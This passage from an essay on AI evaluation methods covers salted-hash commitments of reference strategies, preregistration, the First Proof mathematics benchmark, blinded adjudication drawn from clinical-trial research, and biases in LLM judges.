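6. Publish the file, including the salt. Anyone can now compute the hash and check that it matches.

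The salt matters because people can guess a short list. Suppose a developer can think of 20 plausible strategies for the pipe, and the committed file only lists the chosen ones in a standard format. There are 2²⁰ possible lists, or about a million, and a laptop can hash them all in roughly a second. The developer can then identify the list by its matching hash. With a salt of 128 random bits, the developer would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts (about 3 × 10³⁸) for every possible list, which is infeasible.

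The salt has to stay secret until the file is opened, unlike the salt for a website password, which is usually stored next to the hash. A visible salt stops attackers from using one precomputed table of hashes against everybody, but they can still guess one password at a time. An evaluator who wants to reveal tasks one by one needs a separate hash and salt for each task.

Encrypting the list works too, and First Proof did this with its answers. When a question has one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, developers can also hash their model's answer and compare it with a published hash of the correct one, without seeing the answer key. Strategies still need a matching rule, because "pour in water" and "fill with water" have unrelated hashes.

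### A sealed study

Han and Kim used several of these tools in their rubric study. They committed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests under a version-control tag before sending any of the scored items to the judges. Then they put the rubrics, the judges' settings, the sample and the order of requests into a manifest and sealed it with SHA-256. They extracted the human ratings for the scored items only after sealing the manifest.

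They also list what they changed and why, so readers know about changes they may object to. They made six of the changes after the tag but before the evaluation, including replacing one of the judges and relaxing a preliminary check that one judge had failed.

The proof of the date is weaker than the planning. Han and Kim acknowledge that they self-registered the manifest rather than using an external registry. The paper also gives only the first eight characters of the hash, 3f49c9c4. Eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so a dishonest author could write a new manifest afterwards and keep adding spaces until its hash began with the same eight. A single graphics card could do this in seconds. There's no reason to think Han and Kim did anything like this, but a reader can't rule it out from the paper. They could have posted all 64 characters on a registry for free before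 the first request.

### What a timestamp can't show

Even a perfect timestamp doesn't prove that the evaluator wrote the list before reading the outputs. They could run Systems A and B on Sunday, write a list on Monday that favours B, publish its hash that evening, and officially start the evaluation on Tuesday. An earlier run like this is quick and cheap. Han and Kim's whole evaluation, with nearly 130,000 requests to the judges, took less than a day and cost $236.69.

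*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses *p-hacking*, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Preregistration normally prevents this because researchers register their analysis before the data exist, but they can run a released model as often as they like before registering anything. Thomas and colleagues suggest that researchers develop their method on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then use the first eligible model that comes out.

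The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. None were, since the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the other, models read people's food diaries for two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The later day did about 50% of the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as a successful hack if it was at least 3 percentage points too high.

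| Test | Hacks that worked on one model | Hacks that failed on the next |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The preregistered run is a small sample, and 3 points is a low threshold when each test has only 100 items. In the food task, about a quarter of all usable results crossed that threshold and hacks carried over 27% of the time, so picking a setting because it had just worked gave almost no advantage. In the review task, only about one result in eight crossed it, but hacks carried over 26% of the time, so picking settings this way kept some of its advantage.

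Someone who registered a study on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have had a short wait for the next eligible model, averaging 14.5 days with a median of 10.3 days. Thomas and colleagues registered their study on March 25, 2026, and Grok 4.20 came out six days later.

An evaluator could use the same approach for a reference set by committing the list now and scoring only systems released afterwards. Nobody outside the developer, except perhaps people with early access, could then have read the scored outputs before the list was committed. The 73% figures don't carry over, though, because they concern prompts and settings. If the evaluator wrote the list after reading outputs from one developer's current model, the developer's next model may well tend towards the same strategies, and the list would still inflate its score. The eligibility rule also has to be precise enough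 that an outsider could apply it to any new release. Otherwise the evaluator can wait for a convenient model. The method can't be used to evaluate a system that's already out.

A timestamp also can't show that there was only one list. An evaluator could publish a separate hash for each of the previous section's five lists, wait for the results, and reveal just one that gives the preferred winner. That list would still match its hash and have a genuine timestamp.

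Even if the test waits for the next model, a researcher can secretly register several hacks and reveal only one that works. If each hack has a 27% chance of carrying over, independently of the others, registering four gives about a 72% chance that at least one works. The best defence is for the evaluator to announce in advance, under their own name, the one place where the only valid hash will appear. Any second hash is then at least suspicious.

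Readers of AI evaluations are currently unlikely to notice unopened commitments. Carro and colleagues complain that developers' reports on their own models give very little information about whether the developer ran other benchmarks and left them out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published results into standard records. The paper includes preregistration in its framework for good reporting but leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries, so readers have to look for them there.

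Finally, a timestamp can't show that the list is any good. Even if the two experts sealed their five strategies with a properly salted hash, the skewer might still fail and the list would still be missing compressed air.

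## First Proof, where strategies were registered before the AI systems ran

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not yet published. It ran three batches of ten problems in 2026. For each problem in the second batch, the contributors had to register a short account of their own proof, including its strategy. This is the closest so far to a real trial of committing strategies in advance. The organisers wanted to know whether the systems could find proofs, not which strategies they missed, but they published enough for a reader to compare the registered strategies with the systems' proofs.

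### The February trial

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten questions with encrypted answers, invited anyone to try them, and revealed the answers about a week later, on February 13. Each question came from the research of one of the eleven authors, whose proof was roughly five pages or less and had never been online.

First Proof didn't specify a grading scheme and said its questions weren't yet a benchmark. One difficulty was that a question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert has to judge each answer.

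The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own tests, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI ran an internal model on the same problems and at first thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct, then lowered the number to five after concluding that its proof for Problem 2 was wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

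### What the second batch fixed in advance

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure, which ran from March to June. Contributors had to supply a complete proof of at most eight pages. They also had to register a statement explaining to a general audience of mathematicians what was new in the argument, what the general strategy was, and how hard the problem was. An outside expert then checked each proof, and some contributors revised their proofs in response.

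This is much stronger evidence that a listed strategy works than most benchmarks have. The commitment is weaker in other ways. Nobody wrote a matching rule, because no matching was planned, and the statements vary a lot in detail. Larry Guth's statement for Problem 4 goes through the main steps of the proof. Sucharit Sarkar's statement for Problem 7, on whether a certain kind of space can always be shrunk to a point, is mostly an account of trying to prove that it can and then finding a counterexample, which the statement doesn't describe.

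Almost every statement gives a single strategy. The partial exception is Problem 8, where Sam Payne and Jidong Wang mention two ways to carry out one step and say which they used.

The organisers tested four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine or check its work. They were ProofCouncil, mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University; Moonshot, from UCLA; and Momus, from Princeton. Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, while ProofCouncil and Moonshot relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so three of the four systems shared a model and may well have shared its blind spots.

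Between May 28 and June 1, the organisers ran every system themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human help. They got 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors on OpenAI's end stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6.

### Grading any proof that works

Thirty experts, three for each problem, refereed the solutions in early June. Each solution carried a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written it. Two or three referees read each one and chose from four grades:

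- *Essentially flawless:* any remaining disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions:* the errors are so easy to fix that the referee wouldn't need to check the correction.
- *Major revisions:* the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
- *Reject:* the strategy isn't clearly salvageable.

The editors then turned the referees' recommendations into one verdict, and the top two grades counted as a pass.

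None of these grades depends on using the authors' strategy. The organisers told referees to give the most weight to correctness, and a correct and comprehensible proof couldn't be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The same rules applied to proofs that used an unregistered strategy. Referees also assessed whether each solution contained new ideas.

Seventeen solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil had six, Moonshot and ChatGPT had five each, and Momus had one. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

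### Where the proofs left the registered route

Problem 3 is the clearest case of a system missing the registered strategy and still passing. In this problem, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight is included independently with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the included weights have at least a probability *p* of adding up to *p* or more, whatever the weights are. For example, *p* = 0.6 fails because with two weights of one half, both have to be included to reach 0.6, and the chance of that is only 0.36.

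Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov registered one main insight, that this question is connected to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The conjecture is about how many groups of a given size within a list of numbers must have a nonnegative total if the whole list does. Mathematicians have proved a weak form of it, and the connection turns that result into a proof of the inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

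ProofCouncil never made the connection, although its main tool was a lightly disguised instance of the conjecture. It proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, for every positive whole number *k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. The second family appears to be new. Neither proof covers every case in the other. ProofCouncil's proof covers *p* = 2/7, which is far too big for the authors' method, while theirs covers *p* = 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which isn't in either of ProofCouncil's families. A complete answer may be about as hard as the conjecture. All three referees recommended minor revisions and listed the missing connection as a weakness.

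The connection to the conjecture, which ProofCouncil failed to recognise, seems to have been hard to see. Milojević and Sudakov had written in their registered statement that spotting it takes wide knowledge as well as a nice idea, and none of the other three systems spotted it either. A referee with only ProofCouncil's proof and the authors' solution could easily have forgotten this difficulty and thought the failure careless in hindsight.

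On Problem 5, ProofCouncil took a route close to one that the authors had ruled out. The problem concerns an equation for heat spreading along a rod under constant random jolts, with an extra push that acts only where the temperature is exactly zero. The task is to determine whether the system can have more than one long-run equilibrium. In his statement, Jonathan Mattingly lists several classical methods that one might hope to use, including a coupling argument based on Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for comparing random processes that drift differently. He explains that the extra push is too irregular for these methods, so the authors used newer ones that describe the process's long-run behavior.

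ProofCouncil first controlled the push with a result called the stochastic sewing lemma, then used Girsanov's theorem after all, though for a different kind of bound. Its intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the authors' because it holds at finite times, not just in the long run. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless. A grader who treated Mattingly's statement as an answer key might have rejected the proof on seeing that it used Girsanov's theorem. If a committed list also names strategies that don't work, those entries need evidence too.

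Problem 9 asks for a way to interpret certain coefficients as counts of combinatorial objects, and there's no reason to expect only one. Three systems passed, each with a different interpretation, and none matched the human solution's. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was the nicest of the AI answers, and found it simpler than the human one but a bit less natural.

On Problem 2, by contrast, all three passing solutions followed a published paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz. It proves a famous conjecture about how short a Möbius band made of paper can be, and Schwartz had changed the setting so that nobody could apply its results directly. In his statement, he predicted that an AI would have to either invent its own proof or recognise the paper and translate its arguments, and he added that a correct proof unlike the original would be wildly impressive. The systems translated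 the paper's arguments. ProofCouncil adapted parts of it line by line, reusing Schwartz's terminology and even the same letters as labels, and never cited it. The referees thought a human submission like that would probably have been rejected at once.

A score based on the registered strategy would give full marks to these three solutions and none to ProofCouncil's new results on Problem 3. Matching a listed strategy also doesn't show that the system came up with that strategy.

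### If only the registered strategy had counted

Here is how the 17 passing solutions compare with the registered strategies, going by the editors' summaries of the referee reports:

| Problem | Passing solutions | Followed the authors' approach | Took another route | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
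| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **9** | **5** | **3** |

A grader who accepted only the registered strategy would therefore have rejected at least five correct solutions, or 29% of those that passed. The number of solved problems would have dropped from seven to four, because Problems 3, 5 and 9 would have lost every passing solution.

It would also have changed which system came first:

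| System | Actual passes | Registered strategy only, unclear cases accepted | Registered strategy only, unclear cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Moonshot | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Momus | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ProofCouncil has the most passes under the real grading. If only passing proofs that match a registered strategy are counted, and unclear cases count as matches, it falls behind both Moonshot and ChatGPT, because half of its passing proofs used strategies that weren't registered.

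These counts depend on a matching rule that First Proof never wrote. On Problem 9, ChatGPT's solution clearly uses work by John Lentfer, who co-wrote the problem, and the registered "trick" is a result of Lentfer's. A lenient grader might call that a match, which would leave four rejections and five solved problems. On Problem 2, a strict grader might require both halves of the proof to match, which could rule out at least two more solutions. Schwartz's second half starts from a triangular Möbius band and adjusts it slightly, whereas Moonshot and ChatGPT started from someone else's smooth band and approximated it with flat pieces.

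The 29% comes from seven problems with one listed strategy each, so it also isn't a general error rate for fixed lists. A list with several strategies per problem would presumably have rejected fewer correct proofs, but probably still some, since ProofCouncil's results on Problem 3 seem to have been new to the experts too.

The registered difficulty estimates were a poor guide to what the systems would find. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the question behind Problem 6, and both solutions that passed were essentially flawless. The estimate for Problem 10 was two or three weeks for a strong graduate student, and no system passed. Experts' advance records of how hard a strategy was to find may therefore be of little use in judging whether an AI system should have found it.

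### How firmly the statements were fixed

Contributors supplied their statements as part of problem selection, which ran from March to May, and testing began on May 28. But First Proof published the statements only on June 10, together with the results. Abouzaid and colleagues don't mention a hash or any other sealed copy made before the tests, so outsiders have to rely on the organisers' account of the order of events.

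The wording of some statements suggests that they were written before the AI systems ran. Schwartz described a proof unlike the original as a future possibility. Payne and Wang gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction for Problem 8, and a 40–50% chance of verifying it correctly. These statements would be odd to write after seeing the results, especially since no system passed Problem 8.

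Other statements show that the authors had already consulted AI models. Sylvie Corteel and Lentfer write that "Opus, Gemini and ChatGPT know" the one case of Problem 9 that mathematicians had already solved. In late April, the organisers had contributors try their problems on Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two versions of ChatGPT, with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the ten problems that made it into the benchmark. The published statement for Problem 1 has a footnote reporting a referee's comment, so at least one page changed after a referee had commented.

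Earlier tests are allowed under the rule that a committed set must come before any *scored* output, but they weaken the protection it gives. Contributors had already tried a model closely related to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which three of the scored systems relied on. When they wrote their statements, they could have known which ideas such a model tends to miss and stressed those ideas.

Problem selection matters more. The organisers wanted problems that need an unusual insight rather than a standard approach, and they dropped two candidates after AI models found a shortcut through the literature. Systems will miss the registered strategy more often on problems like these than on ordinary ones.

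The referees didn't know which system wrote each solution, but they knew the authors' solution. They remarked, for instance, that ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 1 used very similar ideas to the human one, and that its attempt at Problem 4 lacked the author's most novel idea. Abouzaid and colleagues don't say whether the referees had also read the registered statements, but one referee had evidently written one of them. A referee on Problem 2 was shocked that Moonshot cited other people's papers but not "mine", and the missing paper was Schwartz's.

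The referees knew the reference solution and still passed solutions that departed from it, which is mildly encouraging for the use of expert judges. However, they had clear instructions to grade correctness, and an expert can check a proof line by line without comparing it to another proof. A judge can't determine just by reading whether a cloth sling will lift a ping-pong ball out of a pipe, so knowing the experts' list might influence that verdict more.

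### The third batch

First Proof tested five newer systems in October 2026. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the procedure, which allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and again withheld the systems' names from about 30 referees. This time the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. None of these scores measures novelty, so readers have to check the referee reports to find out whether a system took its own approach.

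First Proof (2026) reports that every problem could be solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, now running mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the other totals: four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege, and none for Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3.

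Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. First Proof introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one, and Siege left five problems blank. Negative scores would also make it more harmful for a grader to insist on the registered strategy, because a correct proof by another route could drop from 1 to −1, below the zero for not answering. Systems would have a reason to withhold their most original proofs.

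The third batch still had registered statements. Jiang and colleagues later tried the same problems with their own system, Ansatz, and removed the statements from its input so that it wouldn't see the intended answers. The second batch's statements would also have revealed answers. For example, Problem 1 asks whether a certain kind of structure exists, and its authors' statement reveals that it does. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor First Proof's page for the third batch mentions any change in what contributors had to register or when.

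Jiang and colleagues also used the statements for grading. A language model compared what Ansatz had proved with the registered statement and the referees' summaries, then recorded whether the conclusions agreed, Ansatz had proved less, or the conclusions contradicted each other. The model didn't review the proofs in this comparison, so taking an unregistered route didn't count against Ansatz.

A similar comparison could also record which route each proof took, but with only one registered strategy per problem, it wouldn't show much about what a system had missed. Contributors could fix this with little extra work by listing every route they know, including those they didn't take, as Payne and Wang did for one step of Problem 8.

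## Blind adjudication of strategies that are not on the list

Even if experts list every route they know, AI systems will sometimes find others, and an adjudicator has to decide whether those count. In the pipe example, which system did better depends on the rulings on System B's two off-list strategies, the jet of compressed air and the cloth sling. If the adjudicator rejects both, System A leads by 3 strategies to 2. If the adjudicator accepts one, the systems tie at 3 each, and if the adjudicator accepts both, B leads by 4 to 3.

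### Does it work, and is it new?

The adjudicator has to decide whether each strategy works under the task's constraints and whether it's distinct from the listed ones. For example, the sling has to work with the cloth in that garage and the gap around that ball. Whether the air jet is distinct from the vacuum hose depends on the matching rule. Under the rule suggested earlier for oil and water, the jet is new, because a ball that fits snugly in the pipe would stop a jet from getting underneath but wouldn't stop a vacuum hose from working.

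It's better to ask these questions separately, starting with whether the strategy works. Adjudicators can answer that without seeing the list, and one who has already decided that the sling is a new idea may be too lenient about its practical problems.

### What to hide

| Hide from the adjudicator | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Which system produced the strategy | They favour a system they like, or one they helped build |
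| Whether a person or an AI produced it | They give an expert's odd idea more credit than a machine's |
| Whether it's on the list | They assume that listed strategies work and doubt the rest |
| How the ruling would change a score | They notice that one more acceptance puts B ahead |
| What other adjudicators said | They go along with the first ruling |

Whether a strategy is on the list is the hardest of these to hide, because the experts who wrote the list will recognise their own entries. Other people should therefore adjudicate. First Proof hid the systems' names from its referees, but the referees knew the authors' solutions. To judge distinctness, adjudicators can compare strategies in pairs and say whether the two are the same, without learning which are listed.

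### A procedure

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem. For *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues wanted to rate how subjective each trial's outcome was without being influenced by the trial's results. They blanked out the relevant results in the PDFs, and two colleagues at a different location rated the outcomes for most of the trials. The team reports no accidental unmasking.

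A version for AI strategies could go as follows. Some steps have precedents in other research, while others are inferences from the problem:

1. Rewrite every strategy in the same plain style and at a similar length. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, showed raters the same three fields for every solution: a title, the field it came from, and a short description. Rewriting to disguise the author is an inference.
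2. Mix the off-list strategies with listed ones that somebody has tested and with ones that certainly fail, such as lowering a magnet to a plastic ball. Shen and colleagues randomised the order of solutions, but adding items with known answers is an inference.
3. Send the shuffled strategies, the task's constraints and any test results to people who didn't write the list. Stroke trials do something similar. As *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes, local investigators assess patients first, then send scans or video to a central team.
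4. Have at least two adjudicators rule independently. This is standard in medical reviews. For example, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, had two people score the subjectivity of outcomes separately, without seeing any results, before they discussed differences.
5. Settle disagreements by a rule committed along with the list. Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, brought in a third assessor when two couldn't agree.
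6. Before revealing anything, ask the adjudicators to guess which system produced each strategy. Some trials check their blinding this way. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, assessors guessed who had received the real treatment, and did no better than chance overall.

No study appears to have tested the whole procedure on AI strategies. The closest evidence on whether hiding labels matters comes from clinical trials and from experiments with model judges.

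### Blinding in clinical trials

In some trials, the people who assess patients know who got the treatment, and in others they don't. Researchers often compare the results using odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio divides the treated group's odds by the control group's. A value below 1 favours the treatment. The ratio of odds ratios is then

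ROR = OR(unblinded) / OR(blinded),

so a value below 1 means that the treatment looked better to assessors who knew who had received it.

Suppose a trial has 100 treated patients and 100 controls. A blinded assessor counts 30 failures among the treated patients and 40 among the controls, which gives an odds ratio of (30/70) / (40/60) = 0.64. An unblinded assessor counts eight of the 30 treated failures as successes and agrees about everyone else. This changes the verdict on only 4% of the patients, but it lowers the odds ratio to (22/78) / (40/60) = 0.42, which makes the treatment look much better. The ROR is 0.66.

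Hróbjartsson and colleagues found something close to this in 21 trials where blinded and unblinded assessors had judged mostly the same patients. The pooled ROR was 0.64. In a typical trial, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdicts on about 3% of them would have removed the difference. Fairly high agreement between judges therefore doesn't rule out a bias large enough to matter.

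Later reviews differ on how general the effect is. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, surveyed 41 studies and concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found a smaller effect, with moderate certainty at best. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found no effect when they pooled studies that had combined subjective and objective outcomes.

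The main counter-evidence is the study by Moustgaard and colleagues, which Hróbjartsson co-wrote. It compared blinded and unblinded trials within 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes and found no average difference, and no clear sign that lack of blinding mattered more for more subjective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also found no difference from blinding assessors in estimates of drug side effects.

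| Evidence on unblinded assessors | ROR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, mostly the same patients | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues, subjective outcomes | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Pitre and colleagues, comparisons within trials | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Pitre and colleagues, comparisons between trials | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Page and colleagues, all outcomes together | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
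| Moustgaard and colleagues, subjective outcomes | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Xu and colleagues, side effects | 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.07 |

(These rows aren't independent, because the reviews draw on some of the same studies.)

Comparisons within a trial deserve more weight, since trials can differ from one another in many ways besides blinding. Pitre and colleagues also point out that researchers may be more likely to blind a trial when its question is sensitive to bias, which would hide some of the effect in comparisons between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge that confounding could explain their result but still recommend blinding. But trials with two sets of assessors are unusual, and the RORs in Hróbjartsson's 21 trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. It seems most plausible that unblinded assessment exaggerates effects modestly on average, with large differences between cases.

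The bias may not always favour the new treatment. Page and colleagues report an estimate in the opposite direction for one group of trials, which compared an experimental oral version of a drug with the usual intravenous one (a ratio of 1.33, though the interval just included 1). Perhaps the assessors expected the oral version to work less well. Evaluators of AI systems could likewise be biased for or against a system.

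How much of this carries over depends on how the adjudicator reaches a verdict. Bias can have little effect if somebody builds the sling and the ball comes out, but a ruling based only on a description is about as subjective as judging how well a patient is functioning. Whether a strategy is distinct is also a judgment call, unless the matching rule covers the case exactly. In Hróbjartsson's review, trials with clearly subjective outcomes had an ROR of 0.55, compared with 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, and there was no such trend in Moustgaard's larger study.

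One reason to blind adjudicators here is that it is easy. A surgeon can't avoid knowing which operation they performed, but removing a system's name from a paragraph takes seconds, so it is worth doing even if it has only a small chance of preventing a biased ruling.

Errors in off-list rulings can bias a comparison more easily than errors in trial outcomes, because the off-list strategies may come mostly from one system. In the stroke trial described in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, a central assessor sometimes disagreed with a blinded committee, but the errors were similar in both treatment groups and didn't affect the result. In the pipe example, both off-list strategies came from System B, so an adjudicator who is too strict with everything unfamiliar would reject two of B's strategies and none of A's, even without knowing that either system exists.

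### Labels and earlier scores in model judges

Model judges also respond to labels that say who wrote an answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers with invented labels, then swapped the labels and asked again. For GPT-4o, swapping "human" and "LLM" changed how often it picked the first answer by 6 percentage points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing. For Gemma 3 27B, the change on creative writing was 45 points. The models generally preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as AI, and GPT-4o preferred answers labelled as an expert's even more strongly.

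The judges almost never mentioned these labels, so an evaluator can't detect the problem by reading their written explanations. Labeling the author as male or female made little difference, though.

Showing a model judge an earlier score can also lower the score it gives. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the biggest drop, 0.71 points, and passed texts 22 percentage points less often. The effect was weakest for code review.

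They also tested GPT-4.1 on yes-or-no-style decisions closer to an adjudicator's, using marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an earlier classifier's mistakes when it didn't see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it did. In a separate set, it labeled 167 messages correctly on its own, and adding a wrong earlier label made it switch to that label on 17 of them.

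Telling the model to ignore the earlier ruling doesn't reliably work. A warning prevented the loss of accuracy on the second set of messages, but in a test on a scored summary, the score dropped about as much with the warning as without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the earlier ruling out where possible. For adjudication, that means using a fresh session for each ruling, with no record of what other judges decided.

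Both studies used models well behind current ones, which may be less suggestible. But removing a label or an earlier score is so easy that there's little reason to rely on current models being less suggestible.

### Adjudicators who still get it wrong

Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier findings that models favour text they generated themselves, so a model judge might favour its own family's answer even with the names removed. Rewriting the answers should help, but it can change the strategy. If B wrote only "work a cloth under the ball" and the rewriter adds "using a bent wire", the rewriter has turned a vague idea into a usable plan. Someone who won't be adjudicating should compare each rewrite with the original, and none of the systems under test should do the rewriting.

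The idea itself can also be a clue to which method produced it. Shen and colleagues compared two ways of getting models to borrow solutions from other scientific fields. Their raters could see which field each solution came from, and one method may have favoured more distant fields. Hiding the field would have been difficult because it was often part of the idea.

Blinding also doesn't make an adjudicator competent. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* recommends choosing between local and central assessors according to who makes fewer mistakes, but notes that their error rates are often unknown. The evaluator can test adjudicators on the strategies with known answers. If an adjudicator accepts the magnet, or rejects the glue and rod that somebody has already used successfully, the evaluator has a reason to distrust their other rulings. But a few of these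 strategies aren't enough to estimate an error rate. An adjudicator who correctly rejects 10 out of 10 bad strategies could still have a true error rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence). Rejecting 60 out of 60, spread over many tasks, lowers that limit to 5%.

Competent people can also disagree. The study by Shen and colleagues, published in May 2026, compared two methods of getting a model to solve research problems. The baseline method asked the model for solutions from other fields, while the new one had it find an analogous problem in another field first. Four biomedical AI researchers worked in two pairs, with 25 problems per pair. For each problem, they saw one solution from each method and judged whether each solution was a reasonable approach.

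| Solutions | Rated reasonable | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86% | 0.416 |
| Found by analogy | 67% | 0.155 |

If both raters in a pair said yes 67% of the time, they would agree on 56% of solutions by chance. A kappa of 0.155 corresponds to agreement on about 63%, which is barely better than chance. The raters agreed more about which solution was more novel, with a kappa of 0.445.

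The study is small, and the raters weren't experts in every field. They were judging whether an approach made sense, which is a vaguer standard than whether it works. Still, the result is worrying for off-list strategies, because agreement was worst on the solutions that the raters generally found more novel. The people who checked the everyday problems in *MacGyver* agreed much more (0.67), so the ping-pong ball is probably an easier case than computational biology.

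More adjudicators can help, depending on how they combine their rulings. Suppose each of three adjudicators is wrong 20% of the time, independently. A majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. Requiring all three to accept a strategy lets through only 0.8% of the bad ones, but rejects 49% of the good ones. Real adjudicators tend to share some of their mistakes, particularly if they are copies of the same model, so the gain from voting will be smaller.

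Where feasible, trying a strategy is better than voting on it. One solution in Shen's study predicted how individual cells respond to a drug by using a method from economics for modelling different kinds of consumers. A biologist could reasonably have rejected this on paper. When the researchers ran it, it predicted the average response much worse than an existing model did. But combining the two cut the error in the predicted spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13, and predicted the average almost as well as the existing model alone. Whether the method works therefore depends on whether the task is to predict the average or the spread, and on whether methods can be combined. The evaluator has to settle both before anyone adjudicates.

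No experiment can similarly settle whether two strategies are distinct. If the adjudicators keep disagreeing about whether a jet of air and a vacuum hose are the same strategy, the evaluator has to apply the committed tie-breaking rule, even if they dislike the result. The evaluator can clarify the matching rule only for the next set of tasks.

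## Correct software fixes marked wrong by a fixed reference

Adjudicators can accept a solution that isn't on the reference list only if someone sends it to them. SWE-bench and its successors, the best-known tests of AI coding, don't send answers to adjudicators. They grade every answer automatically, using tests that came with one person's solution, and any answer that fails those tests is marked wrong. These benchmarks therefore offer the best available measure of how much correct work can be rejected when grading relies on a fixed reference.

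### How one fix becomes the standard

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real software project in which somebody reported a problem (an *issue*) and a developer fixed it and added tests to confirm that the fix worked. The benchmark gives an AI system the issue and the code as it was before the fix. The system writes its own change, called a *patch*, which has to pass two sets of tests it never sees. The *evaluation tests* fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. The *regression tests* pass before and after the fix, and check that a patch doesn't break anything else.

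SWE-bench Verified has 500 of these tasks, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks and more detailed instructions.

The hidden tests have the same defect as an incomplete list of strategies. The people who wrote them had one solution in mind, and the tests were then used to judge every other solution. They differ from a preregistered list in that nobody wrote them to keep hindsight out of grading, and they check what the code does rather than name ways of doing it, so different fixes can pass.

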